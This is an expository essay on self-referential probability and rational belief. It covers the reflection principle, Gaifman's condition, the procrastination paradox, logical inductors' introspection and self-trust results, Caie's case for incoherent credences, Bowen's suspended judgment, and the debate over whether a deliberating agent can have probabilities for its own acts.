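The agent is certain that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n for some number n, but for each ordinary number n it is certain that this inequality is false. The law "for every n, P(G) > 1 − 1/n" therefore has probability 0, while the conjunction of any finite number of its instances has probability 1. Gaifman's condition requires these two values to match, so it fails by the largest possible amount.

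For ordinary arithmetic, a prior can satisfy Gaifman's condition only if no program can approximate that prior. But no coherent assignment, computable or not, can satisfy both Gaifman's condition and the reflection principle. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle has to put all its probability on models with nonstandard numbers.

This mistake could affect what an agent does. In one example, an endless series of agents share the same probabilities, and one of them must press a button. Each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let Eₖ be the statement that some agent after number k presses, and suppose P(Eₖ) is below 1. Eₖ₊₁ implies Eₖ, so P(Eₖ₊₁) is below 1 too. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain of that, so they are certain that agent k + 1 presses. But then P(Eₖ) = 1, a contradiction. So every Eₖ has probability 1, and no agent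 ever presses the button because each is certain that a later one will.

This is the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails this test, and shows that agents using reflective oracles can also postpone the task forever. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) allows these oracles to answer randomly when a probability equals the threshold they are asked about.

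### Why the agent can't believe its own principle

The agent is certain of each true statement "a < P(φ) < b" separately, but it must assign probability 0 to Q, the general claim that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle.

To see why, suppose Q and G are both true, where G is again equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Since G is true, P(G) is below 1. Q then implies that the agent is certain that P(G) < 1. Since that statement is equivalent to G, coherence requires P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. So Q and G can't both be true, and PA can prove this. Since the agent gives G probability 1, it must give Q probability 0.

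The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. The result came out of an attempt to build an agent that would start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and gain confidence through repeated conditioning. This cannot work, because the starting probability would have to be 0, and conditioning never raises a probability of 0.

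A commenter suggested adding a margin of error ε to the principle. Another replied that if the margin also applies to the agent's certainty, the agent is already certain to within ε of each separate instance: if a < P(φ) < b, the agent gives probability above 1 − ε to "a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε". A single statement covering every φ would be more useful, but the commenters suspected that it too is impossible when ε is small. Nobody in the discussion gave a full proof.

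### Leaving the liar unsettled

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth leaves the ordinary liar, "this sentence is not true", without a truth value. Campbell-Moore extends the idea to probability. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, and each world specifies the agent's probabilities for all the worlds. Truth values then spread in stages:

1. At first, only sentences that don't mention P have truth values.
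2. "P(φ) ≥ r" becomes true once the worlds where φ is already true have total probability at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have total probability above 1 − r.
3. The second step repeats until it settles no new sentences. No truth value ever changes.

Suppose a coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and the agent gives each outcome probability 1/2 in both worlds. "P(heads) ≥ 1/2" becomes true in the first round, and "the agent is certain that P(heads) ≥ 1/2" becomes true in the second. The liar sentence with threshold 1/2, called G, never gets a truth value because its truth value depends on itself. The theory only requires its probability to be in [0, 1]. "Heads or G" is true in the heads world and unsettled in the tails world, so its probability must be in [1/2, 1].

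"G or not G" also stays unsettled, so the theory can't give it the probability 1 that the usual axioms require. Giving up this requirement allows a form of introspection, which *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* states with a truth predicate. If it is true that P(φ) ≥ r, the agent is certain that this is true. A suitable version of Gaifman's condition also holds when the probabilities over worlds are countably additive.

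MIRI's excerpt from the 2013 paper criticises theories that leave some sentences undefined, because the language can't express which sentences are undefined and nothing limits how many there are. This is a serious problem for an agent that reasons about itself. The agent could sensibly believe of its own probabilities that "for every φ, P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1", but such a theory leaves this statement undefined because one of its instances is about the liar sentence.

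Another of Campbell-Moore's constructions represents the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, an approach that philosophers call imprecise probability. Suppose one function in the set gives the liar probability 0 and another gives it 1. The liar is true under the first function and false under the second, so updating changes the first value to 1 and the second to 0, which leaves the set of values unchanged. A set can therefore be stable when no single function is, and Campbell-Moore presents this as a new argument for imprecise probabilities.

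### Revising forever

The revision theory of truth keeps classical logic and lets the liar's truth value change forever. One starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses it to evaluate all sentences, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) contrasts the liar with the sentence "it is true that 0 = 0", which settles as true.

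We can add probability by letting P(φ) be the fraction of stages so far at which φ was true. If the liar starts out false, its frequency is 0, which is below 1/2, so it is true at the next stage. Its frequency is then 1/2, which is not below 1/2, so it becomes false, and the frequency falls to 1/3. The truth values keep alternating, but the frequency tends to 1/2. With a threshold of 0.3, it tends to 0.3. The reflection principle requires the same values.

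The sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1" also behaves as before. If G starts out true, its frequency is 1, so it is false at the second stage and true at every later finite stage. Its frequencies are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or 1 − 1/k after k stages for k ≥ 2. Each stage uses the frequency from the stages before it, so for each n the statement "P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" is false at every finite stage after stage n + 1, and its frequency tends to 0. But "there is an n such that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" is true at every finite stage from the third onwards, so its frequency tends to 1. Gaifman's condition therefore fails in the limit, even though every finite stage uses only the ordinary numbers. The smallest n that makes the statement true keeps growing, so in the limit no ordinary number makes it true.

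The process then continues beyond the finite stages. At the first infinite stage, P(G) is 1, so G is false again. Campbell-Moore accepts that identifying any one stage as correct is problematic, so the theory doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should use.

### Axioms instead of constructions

A more cautious approach is to write down axioms for self-referential probability and see what they allow. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) study two such axiom systems in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*. "Type-free" means that the probability symbol applies to sentences that contain it.

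The weaker system, RKf, has the usual rules for finitely many sentences and a rule called Necessitation, which allows us to derive P(φ) = 1 once we have proved φ in the system. RKf has an interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers in which all its theorems are true. The stronger system, RKσ, works with the real numbers and adds Gaifman's condition as an axiom. RKσ is consistent but has no such interpretation.

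The proof of this last result adapts an argument about truth by the philosopher Vann McGee. Write C₁ for "P(γ) = 1", C₂ for "P(C₁) = 1", C₃ for "P(C₂) = 1", and so on. Let γ be equivalent to "at least one of C₁, C₂, C₃, … is false".

1. Suppose γ is false. Then every Cₙ is true, so each of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on has probability 1.
2. By Gaifman's condition, "every Cₙ is true" has probability 1. This is equivalent to not-γ, so P(γ) = 0.
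3. But C₁ is true, so P(γ) = 1. This is a contradiction, so RKσ proves γ.
4. By Necessitation, RKσ proves C₁, then C₂, then C₃ and so on. It proves every one of these statements, and also proves that one of them is false.

Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction, and recommend RKf as the background theory for debates about rational belief. Although RKf is minimal, it rules out much of what philosophers have wanted to say about self-knowledge.

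One can't consistently add the introspection axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1" and also make the agent certain of its consequences. To see why, let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". If P(λ) were 1, introspection would make the agent certain that P(λ) = 1, and so certain that λ is false. P(λ) would then be 0, so P(λ) can't be 1. This proves λ, and Necessitation then gives P(λ) = 1, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't show that introspection must fail for some sentence. Similarly, Christiano's agent can satisfy the reflection principle but can't believe that it does. The converse of introspection, "if P("P(φ) = 1") = 1, then P(φ) = 1", is consistent with RKf.

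Another casualty is a principle of self-trust that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought should be uncontroversial. It requires that

P(φ given "P(φ) = a") = a,

whenever the condition has positive probability. Apply this to λ with a = 1. If "P(λ) = 1" has positive probability, λ should have probability 1 given that condition. But λ is false whenever the condition is true, so its conditional probability is 0. The condition must therefore have probability 0. Since it is equivalent to not-λ, this means that P(λ) = 1, and Necessitation makes the agent certain of the condition that was supposed to have probability 0.

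Van Fraassen also proposed a version in which an agent defers to the probabilities it will have later. Critics point out that an agent shouldn't defer to tomorrow's belief that it can fly if it expects to take a drug that will cause that belief. Cieśliński and colleagues object on logical grounds that an agent that follows this principle, and whose probabilities will stay the same, can't be certain that they will.

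### Prices that refer to themselves

A logical inductor revises its prices every day, so a sentence can refer to its own price on a particular day. A finite computation determines the price on day n, and PA can eventually prove what it is. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor learns to predict these proofs.

Their introspection theorem covers any sequence of sentences φₙ, lower bounds aₙ, upper bounds bₙ and positive margins δₙ that a program can produce in polynomial time, where the margins tend to 0. For any such choice, there are errors εₙ that also tend to 0, such that on every day n:

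- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose φₙ costs 70 cents today. The statement "φₙ costs between 60 and 80 cents today" is then true, and PA will eventually prove it. If such statements were cheap infinitely often, a trader could keep buying them and collecting a dollar for each. A trader's orders must change gradually with prices, though, so the trader can't detect exactly when a price crosses a bound. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when the price is within δₙ of a bound. The margin δₙ has the same role as the open intervals in the reflection principle, but it is an ordinary positive number that shrinks over time.

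To construct a version of the liar sentence, fix a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and for each day n let χₙ be equivalent to "χₙ costs less than p on day n". The price of χₙ on day n tends to p as n grows. If the price were at least 5 cents below p infinitely often, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could buy it for less than p and later collect $1. If the price were at least 5 cents above p infinitely often, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell it for more than p and never have to pay out. The same argument works for any positive margin.

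The market can set the price so close to p that no trader can reliably exploit the side it is on. If the price is just below p, χₙ is true and each share earns slightly more than 1 − p dollars. But a trader that buys ten shares at that price also buys about ten at a price just above p, where χₙ is false and each share loses about p dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking someone about the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". A reasonable answer is very close to 80%, with no confidence about which side of 80% it will turn out to be on.

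Because the prices are calibrated, if the proportion of days on which χₙ is true converges, it must converge to p. When p is 80%, this means the price is just below 80 cents on about 80% of days. Christiano's agent divides its probability between models in the same proportions.

The sentence with threshold 1 causes less trouble for the inductor. Let Gₙ be equivalent to "Gₙ costs less than $1 on day n". The price of Gₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, and Gₙ is true whenever that price is below $1. The gap between the price and $1 can be an ordinary positive number on each day and still shrink towards 0, so the inductor doesn't need a nonstandard number.

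### Trusting later prices

The self-trust theorem is about prices on day f(n), which can be any day after n that is easy enough to compute. Informally, the inductor should now give φₙ probability at least p, conditional on φₙ costing more than p on day f(n). This resembles van Fraassen's principle, and a version with a sharp threshold would fail for the same reason. If φₙ is equivalent to "φₙ costs less than 50 cents on day f(n)", then φₙ is false given a later price above 50 cents, and its conditional probability should be 0.

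The theorem avoids this by giving partial weight to prices just above the threshold. Let W be 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is p + δ or more, and increase evenly in between. Then, according to the prices on day n,

expected value of (W if φₙ is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × (expected value of W) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ tends to 0. When W has a substantial expected value, this means roughly that φₙ has probability at least p, given that its later price will be clearly above p. In the liar example, with δ = 0.01, a later price of 50.01 cents gives W a value of only 0.01. The inductor expects the later price to be very close to 50 cents, so both expected values are close to 0 and the inequality holds.

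The inductor therefore treats its later prices much as it would treat the opinion of someone who has thought longer. The drug objection doesn't apply, because the later prices come from the same algorithm working from more theorems. However, an agent whose hardware might fail before day f(n) would need a further reason to trust the output.

All these results are about prices on particular days. The reflection principle cannot hold for the limiting prices of a logical inductor. If it did, the inductor would give probability 1 in the limit to every true statement of the form "the limiting price of φ is between a and b". By non-dogmatism, PA would have to prove all these statements. Provided that PA proves no false ones, a program could then compute the limiting prices by searching for proofs of ever narrower bounds. But the limiting prices are coherent with PA, so no program can compute them.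 The inductor's estimates of its current prices can therefore become very accurate, but some true statements about its limiting prices must get probability below 1 even in the limit.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Liar with threshold 1/2 | Knowledge of its own probabilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection principle | exactly 1/2 | accurate to within any positive margin | Gaifman's condition, and belief in the principle itself |
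| Kripke-style semantics | anywhere from 0 to 1 | introspection, stated with a truth predicate | single values, and certainty of "G or not G" |
| Revision by frequencies | frequency tends to 1/2 | accurate only about the previous stage | a single correct set of probabilities |
| RKf | not determined | introspection can't be an axiom | most principles of self-knowledge and self-trust |
| Logical induction | price tends to 1/2 | accurate to within a shrinking margin | full coherence on any given day, and reflection for limiting prices |

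All three approaches that lead to 1/2 do so because any other value would give the agent evidence against it. They differ in how they represent the remaining uncertainty about which side of 1/2 the value is on. The reflection principle uses infinitely small differences, which leads to the clash with Gaifman's condition. Revision and logical induction use a sequence of values instead, but revision doesn't specify when the agent should stop and act.

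Logical induction has the clearest advantage for a bounded agent because it gives computable probabilities at every step and its errors are ordinary numbers. However, its guarantees about its own probabilities also hold only in the long run.

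## What should an agent believe when its belief affects the truth?

Alice will be promoted if and only if her credence (her degree of belief) that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Let b be the sentence "Alice will be promoted". Semantic theories of the probabilistic liar describe which values a sentence like b can have, but Alice also wants to know what she ought to believe. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that her best credences are 1/2 in b and 1 in not-b. These add up to 3/2 rather than 1, so if he is right, rationality can require an agent to be incoherent.

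### Caie's argument from accuracy

James Joyce published the best-known accuracy argument for coherence in 1998. It assumes that credences should be as close as possible to the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Alice has credence x in b and y in not-b. Her squared error is (1 − x)² + y² if b is true, and x² + (1 − y)² if b is false.

For every incoherent pair of credences, some coherent pair has a smaller error whether b is true or false. For example, (1/4, 3/4) seems better than (1/2, 1). Its error is 1.125 instead of 1.25 if b is true, and 0.125 instead of 0.25 if b is false.

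But Alice's credences determine whether b is true. If she adopts (1/4, 3/4), b becomes true and her error is 1.125. If she adopts (1/2, 1), b is false and her error is only 0.25. Caie therefore measures each pair of credences against the truth values that the sentences would have if Alice held that pair:

1. If x is at least 1/2, b is false and the error is x² + (1 − y)². The smallest possible value is 0.25, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.
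2. If x is below 1/2, b is true and the error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25.
3. If the credences are coherent, y = 1 − x. The error is then 2x² when x is at least 1/2 and 2(1 − x)² when it is below. The smallest possible value is 0.5, at (1/2, 1/2).

The best incoherent pair therefore has half the error of the best coherent pair. Campbell-Moore shows that (1/2, 1) also has the smallest error under many other measures, provided that they depend only on each credence's distance from the truth and decrease as these distances shrink.

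Caie also argues from self-knowledge. An agent that always knows which side of 1/2 its credence in b is on can't be coherent, so rationality can't require both coherence and this self-knowledge. Caie rejects the coherence requirement because he finds it implausible that rationality could require an agent to be ignorant of its own beliefs.

Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, defends part of the opposite choice. She argues that even an agent that is badly wrong about its own beliefs can avoid bets that guarantee a loss if it follows a suitable rule linking its beliefs to its beliefs about them. This makes ignorance of one's own beliefs less damaging than many philosophers have supposed. Caie could still object that coherence would require Alice to have this ignorance, which is stranger than allowing it.

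### Betting on b

The Dutch book argument runs into the same problem. Suppose Alice buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if b is true, at a price equal to her credence in b. If her credence is at least 1/2, b is false, and a bookie can sell her a worthless ticket for 50 cents or more. If it is below 1/2, b is true, and the bookie can buy a ticket from her for less than 50 cents and collect $1. Every credence in b therefore exposes her to a sure loss, so avoiding sure losses can't distinguish rational credences from irrational ones.

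Caie suggests that an agent in this position should minimize its possible loss, although Campbell-Moore reports that Caie doesn't think Dutch book arguments have any real force. The result depends on which bets are considered. The table shows Alice's loss when the bookie takes the profitable side of each bet.

| Credences in b and not-b | b is | Squared error | Loss on b alone | Loss on not-b alone | Loss on both tickets together |
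|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | false | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 1/2 and 1 | false | 0.25 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | true | 1.125 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 |

With credences 1/2 and 1, Alice loses as little as possible on each ticket taken separately, but she will pay $1.50 for two tickets that together pay $1. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise all three losses at once. If Alice wants to minimise her average loss on the single tickets, she should choose (1/2, 1). If she wants to minimise the larger of those two losses, she cannot get it below 50 cents, and the coherent pair (1/2, 1/2) does equally well. The betting version therefore supports incoherence only under some ways of combining losses.

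### Where Caie's criterion leads

Campbell-Moore's main objection to the accuracy argument is that the same criterion leads to much stranger requirements than incoherence in a single case:

- *Equivalent sentences.* The sentence "b and b" is equivalent to b, but Alice can give them different credences. With credence 1/2 in b, both are false, so her best credence in "b and b" is 0. Benja Fallenstein pointed out this kind of failure.
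- *Self-knowledge.* Let d be true exactly when the agent's credence in d is at most 1/2. The best credence in d is 1/2, which makes d true. The agent's credence in d is then at most 1/2, but it gives this fact only credence 1/2. Caie gave up coherence partly to save self-knowledge, and here his criterion makes the agent give up self-knowledge as well.
- *Negative credences.* Let e be true exactly when the agent's credence in e lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. A credence of −1/4 makes e false with an error of 1/16, while a credence of 1/2 makes it false with an error of 1/4. We could simply ban negative credences, but accuracy arguments are supposed to explain why credences lie between 0 and 1.

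The criterion also depends on how one measures error. Let h be true exactly when the agent's credence in h is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while its credence in not-h is at least 0.2. The two serious candidates for the credences in h and not-h are (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), and both make h true. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.20, so (0.6, 0.2) is better. Without squaring, the errors are 0.5 and 0.6, so (0.5, 0) is better. The unsquared error is the agent's total loss on single tickets, so an agent that minimises its squared error doesn't always minimise its betting losses.

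Campbell-Moore shows that a weaker rule is unlikely to replace coherence, because in a rich enough language a great many pairs of credences are best for some sentence. With squared error, this holds for every pair whose error is below 0.5 for at least one truth value of the sentence. For example, (0.9, 0.3) is best for a sentence that is true if the agent has exactly those credences but false if its credences are any closer to (1, 0).

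These results make Caie's criterion a much less attractive account of rational belief, and give us a reason to ask whether we should credit a belief for changing the world. They don't refute Caie, because he could accept them all as consequences of letting agents choose the facts they will be judged by.

### Greaves's cases

Hilary Greaves, whose example Campbell-Moore adapted for Alice, described several situations in which a belief affects what is true. In one, a climber can escape from a ledge only by jumping across a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence therefore fits the chance perfectly. But his expected squared error for the sentence "I will make it" is

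x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and largest when x is 1/2. If he cares only about having accurate beliefs, certainty of falling is as good as certainty of success.

In Greaves's own version of the promotion case, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will be promoted. Only a credence of 1/2 matches the chance, and it also gives the smallest expected error. So judging a credence by its effects gives the same answer here as judging it by its fit with the chances.

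They differ in the case of the epistemic imps. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2.

- If Emily believes her eyes, x = 1 and each of the ten comes out with chance 1/2. Her best credence about each is 1/2, with an error of 0.25, so her total error is 2.5.
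- If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, x = 0 and all ten are certain to come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her only error is 1, for the child she refuses to believe in.

The false belief therefore lowers her total error by 1.5. With four children in the summerhouse, the two options would be equally good, and with fewer than four, she should believe what she sees even if she cares only about total accuracy.

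Most people think that Emily should believe her eyes however many children there are. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein explain this by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. One can evaluate the act by its effects, like any other act. The state is meant to represent the world, so one should evaluate it by how well it fits the world, not by whether it makes the world easier to represent. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, uses this distinction against Caie's argument, and Campbell-Moore also accepts the distinction.

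If they are right, Caie has shown that moving to (1/2, 1) is a good act for someone who wants a low error, but not that (1/2, 1) is a rational state to be in. An agent in that state knows that b is false, so credence 1/2 in b fits poorly with what it knows.

But Alice's situation is harder than Emily's. Emily's evidence about the child in front of her doesn't depend on what she believes, so judging her credences by their fit gives her a clear answer. Alice's evidence about b changes as soon as her credence crosses 1/2.

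### Holding the agent's credences fixed

Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should use its current credences to work out what is true, then ask which credences would be most accurate if those facts stayed fixed. Suppose Alice's current credences are 1/3 in b and 2/3 in not-b.

| How Alice compares other credences | Best credences |
|---|---|
| By the error she would have if she adopted them | 1/2 and 1 |
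| By their expected error, weighted by her current credences | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| By their error given what her current credences make true | 1 and 0 |

Weighting by current credences is the usual method in accuracy arguments, and it makes every coherent agent content with the credences it has. Campbell-Moore rejects it here because it treats the agent's credences like any other unknown fact. Her example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails, but also certain that her credence in heads and her credence in tails are both 1. Sophie's credences can be coherent, so by this method she has no reason to change them, even though she is wrong about her credence in heads, which is actually 0.

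Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the last method for an agent that knows its own credences. Alice knows that her credence in b is 1/3, so she knows that b is true and that the most accurate credences are 1 and 0. Once she adopts them, b becomes false, and the most accurate credences are 0 and 1. Adopting those makes b true again. Whatever precise credence she adopts, a different one is then more accurate, so the steps repeat forever, as in the revision theory.

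On this view, Alice should not use her credences as betting prices. If her credence in b is 0, she can work out that b is true, so she should pay anything up to $1 for a ticket on it. Betting this way, she avoids every sure loss. For the sentence "a fair coin lands heads or b", Campbell-Moore tentatively suggests a price of 50 cents if Alice's credence in b is at least 1/2, and $1 otherwise.

This advice protects Alice's money, but it makes her credence hard to interpret. Someone who pays 99 cents for a ticket on b appears to believe b, and a philosopher who defines credences by betting behaviour has to say that she does. Campbell-Moore accepts that the advice requires a different view of credence. If Alice changes her credences to match her prices, the prices change as well, so Campbell-Moore suggests she should perhaps leave her credences alone and bet at odds that differ from them.

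### Suspending judgment

Bowen thinks an ideal agent should be able to do better, because it knows in advance that any precise credence will be unstable. She argues that it should suspend judgment. This parallels a familiar response to the ordinary liar paradox, which is to say that the liar sentence is neither true nor false.

Someone who has considered the evidence about whether aliens exist and found it inconclusive suspends judgment. This is more than having no opinion, which could just mean never having thought about the question. One of Bowen's rules is that an agent should suspend judgment if any other attitude would violate some norm of rationality. Every precise credence in b violates either coherence or self-knowledge, so by this rule the agent should suspend judgment about b.

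Bowen gives two reasons not to represent suspended judgment as credence 1/2, though that would be simplest. First, an agent that knows a coin is fair has credence 1/2 in heads and isn't suspending judgment about anything relevant. Second, an agent that suspends judgment on whether each of three coins of unknown bias will land heads should presumably also suspend judgment on whether all three will. But if it has credence 1/2 in heads for each coin and treats the coins as independent, its credence that all three will land heads is 0.125, and its credence that at least one will is 0.875.

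She represents suspension with imprecise credences instead. The agent has a set of coherent credence functions, and it suspends judgment on a sentence only if their values for that sentence range from below 1/2 to above 1/2. If the values for each coin landing heads run from 0.2 to 0.8, the values for "all three land heads" run from 0.008 to 0.512, so the agent still suspends judgment. With four coins, the highest value is 0.41, and the agent leans towards thinking that at least one will land tails. This seems reasonable, because nobody should suspend judgment on whether a hundred such coins will all land heads.

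Bowen doesn't require the range to include 0 or 1. When the agent learns something, it updates every function in the set, but updating never changes a probability of 0 or 1. An agent whose values for a sentence run all the way from 0 to 1 would therefore keep that range whatever evidence it received.

### Does the liar return for sets?

Suspending judgment on b helps only if it doesn't settle whether b is true. Suppose Alice's set of credences in b ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and her credence counts as below 1/2 only if every value in the set is below 1/2. Then b is false. Alice can work this out, so every value should drop to 0, but that makes b true and the cycle starts again. A bookie who knows the rule can also sell her a worthless $1 ticket on b for just under 20 cents, since that price is below the ticket's expected value under every credence function in her set.

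Campbell-Moore avoids this by evaluating b separately for each credence function in the set, so updating a set that contains 0 and 1 swaps the two values. But Bowen treats the whole set as Alice's definite attitude, so we can naturally ask what the whole set makes true.

A sentence can also refer to Alice's set explicitly. Let r be true exactly when every value the set gives to r is below 1/2, and suppose Alice knows which values her set contains.

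- If all the values are below 1/2, r is true. Alice knows this, so all the values should be 1.
- If any value is at least 1/2, r is false. Alice knows this too, so all the values should be 0.

No set of values is stable. Even the set containing 0 and 1 fails, because it makes r false, so 1 is the wrong value. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, meaning that the terms of a solution to a paradox can be used to restate it.

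Bowen accepts that suspending judgment doesn't solve the revenge problem. She answers that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude, so that there is no fact about exactly which set of credences it has. We can represent this attitude by a collection of sets, each of which is an acceptable way to make it precise. For r, the collection could contain one set containing only 0 and another containing only 1. The first set makes r true and the second makes it false, so updating turns each set into the other and the collection stays the same.

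One can then write a sentence about the collection, and Bowen responds by adding another level of indeterminacy. This handles each new sentence, but no single level handles them all. If the language can express a sentence about every level at once, it would seem that no level can handle that sentence. Campbell-Moore objected to language hierarchies because they rule out general claims about an agent's beliefs, and a hierarchy of attitudes could have the same drawback.

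Bowen also has to explain why b and r deserve different attitudes if both are cases of indeterminacy. She argues that indeterminacy covers several related phenomena and that no single attitude is right for all of them. This is defensible, but it makes the proposal more complicated than the original advice to suspend judgment.

### Ideal agents and bounded agents

An ideal agent that knows its own credences exactly can't have a credence in b that is both precise and coherent. Caie gives up coherence and Bowen gives up precision. The axioms that Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb recommended in 2024 keep coherence for finitely many sentences, but one can't add full introspection to them. No theorem determines which of these to choose. Caie's choice depends on judging credences by their effects, and Emily's case is a strong reason not to do that.

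A bounded agent may not know its own credences exactly, and this uncertainty can make coherence the most accurate policy. Suppose Alice aims for Caie's credences of 1/2 in b and 1 in not-b, but her credence in b ends up very slightly below 1/2. Then b is true, and her squared error jumps from about 0.25 to about 1.25. If she is equally likely to end up on either side of 1/2, her expected error is about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the coherent pair of 1/2 and 1/2. In that situation, 1/2 is the best credence in not-b as well as in b.

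This doesn't refute Caie for every bounded agent. If Alice can keep her credence within 0.01 of a target, she can aim for a credence of 0.51 in b and 1 in not-b. Her credence in b then lies between 0.50 and 0.52, b is certainly false, and her error is at most about 0.27. Caie's argument depends on whether the agent can choose its own credences and keep them there despite the evidence.

A logical inductor can't do this, because traders force the price of its version of the liar towards 50 cents, and the price of the negation also tends to 50 cents. The combined squared error tends to 0.5, twice what Caie's credences would achieve, but no trader can profit from the difference. Traders profit when prices fit the facts poorly, and they have no way to reward the market for setting prices that would make the facts easier to predict.

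Bowen allows that a real agent might reasonably keep changing its credence in b, since each change gives it new evidence. Her complaint about instability applies to an ideal agent, which can foresee the whole cycle before it begins. A bounded agent may have to act partway through the cycle, and the accuracy arguments don't determine which of its successive credences it should act on.

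## Why do predictions of one's own decision lead to bad choices?

An agent choosing between two acts can make "I will take the first one" true by deciding to take it. Some philosophers hold that the agent can't sensibly give this statement a probability while it is still deciding. This is a practical issue for a program that can read its own code, because it may be able to prove things about its choice before making it, and these proofs can lead it to choose badly.

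### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for its own acts?

In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn proposed that decision models should contain no subjective probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both allow an observer to predict what the agent will do. Marion Ledwig's chapter in van der Hoek's *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency* (2006) discusses Spohn's example of a man who thinks he probably won't wear shorts next winter. Spohn says that such a remark is out of place once the man has to decide whether to wear them. Similarly, if a friend asks whether he is coming to a party and he says "yes", he is accepting an invitation rather than predicting what he will do.

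Spohn's main argument uses betting prices. In a bet on rain, only the ratio of price to prize matters, so an agent that would pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket would pay $7 for a $10 one. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), shows why a bet on one's own act is different. Suppose act A is worth $4 less to the agent than act B. If a bet on A costs $10 and pays $15, the agent gains $5 by winning, so it should take the bet and do A. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the gain is only $2, so it should refuse the bet and do B. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so no ratio represents the agent's probability for A.

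Levi gives a different betting argument, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose A is worth $5, B is worth $3, and a $1 ticket on A costs 90 cents. The agent can do either act, with or without buying the ticket. Its best option is to buy the ticket and do A, which is worth $5.10. The same reasoning works for every price up to $1, so the agent's probability for A would have to be 1. But in Levi's view, an act that the agent is certain it won't take is no longer an option. If he is right, only rational options are left, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that probabilities for one's own acts are useless in deliberation because they can't be used to calculate expected values without this result, but he does not say that they are incoherent.

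Critics mostly reject the step from prices to probabilities. Rabinowicz compares Levi's agent to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent may be willing to bet on A and do A, but not to make the bet alone. Levi replies that his agent has no such doubt because it controls both the bet and the act. He seems right about this case, but then a price that the agent can justify by its own action is a poor measure of what it believed beforehand. Alan Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake in a panic.

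Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not affect the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a price for a $1 ticket on A, and the other party then chooses whether the agent must buy the ticket or sell it. As long as the agent has no idea which side it will get, the agreement gives it no reason to do A or to avoid it. Suppose its probability for A is 0.7. At a price of 60 cents, it expects to gain 10 cents as the buyer but lose 10 cents as the seller. An agent that judges the agreement by the worse of the two outcomes will accept only a price of 70 cents. Rabinowicz concedes that the method would seldom work in practice, because people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will get.

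Hájek also objects that a bounded agent may be certain it will choose rationally without having worked out which act is rational. Until it works this out, it can't rule out the bad options. Levi's argument is therefore weakest for reasoners with limited time, which need to deliberate because they don't see the answer immediately.

Hájek adds that a ban on act probabilities would spread to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the ban, he couldn't assign any probability to her worrying, because it would equal his probability of going to Iraq.

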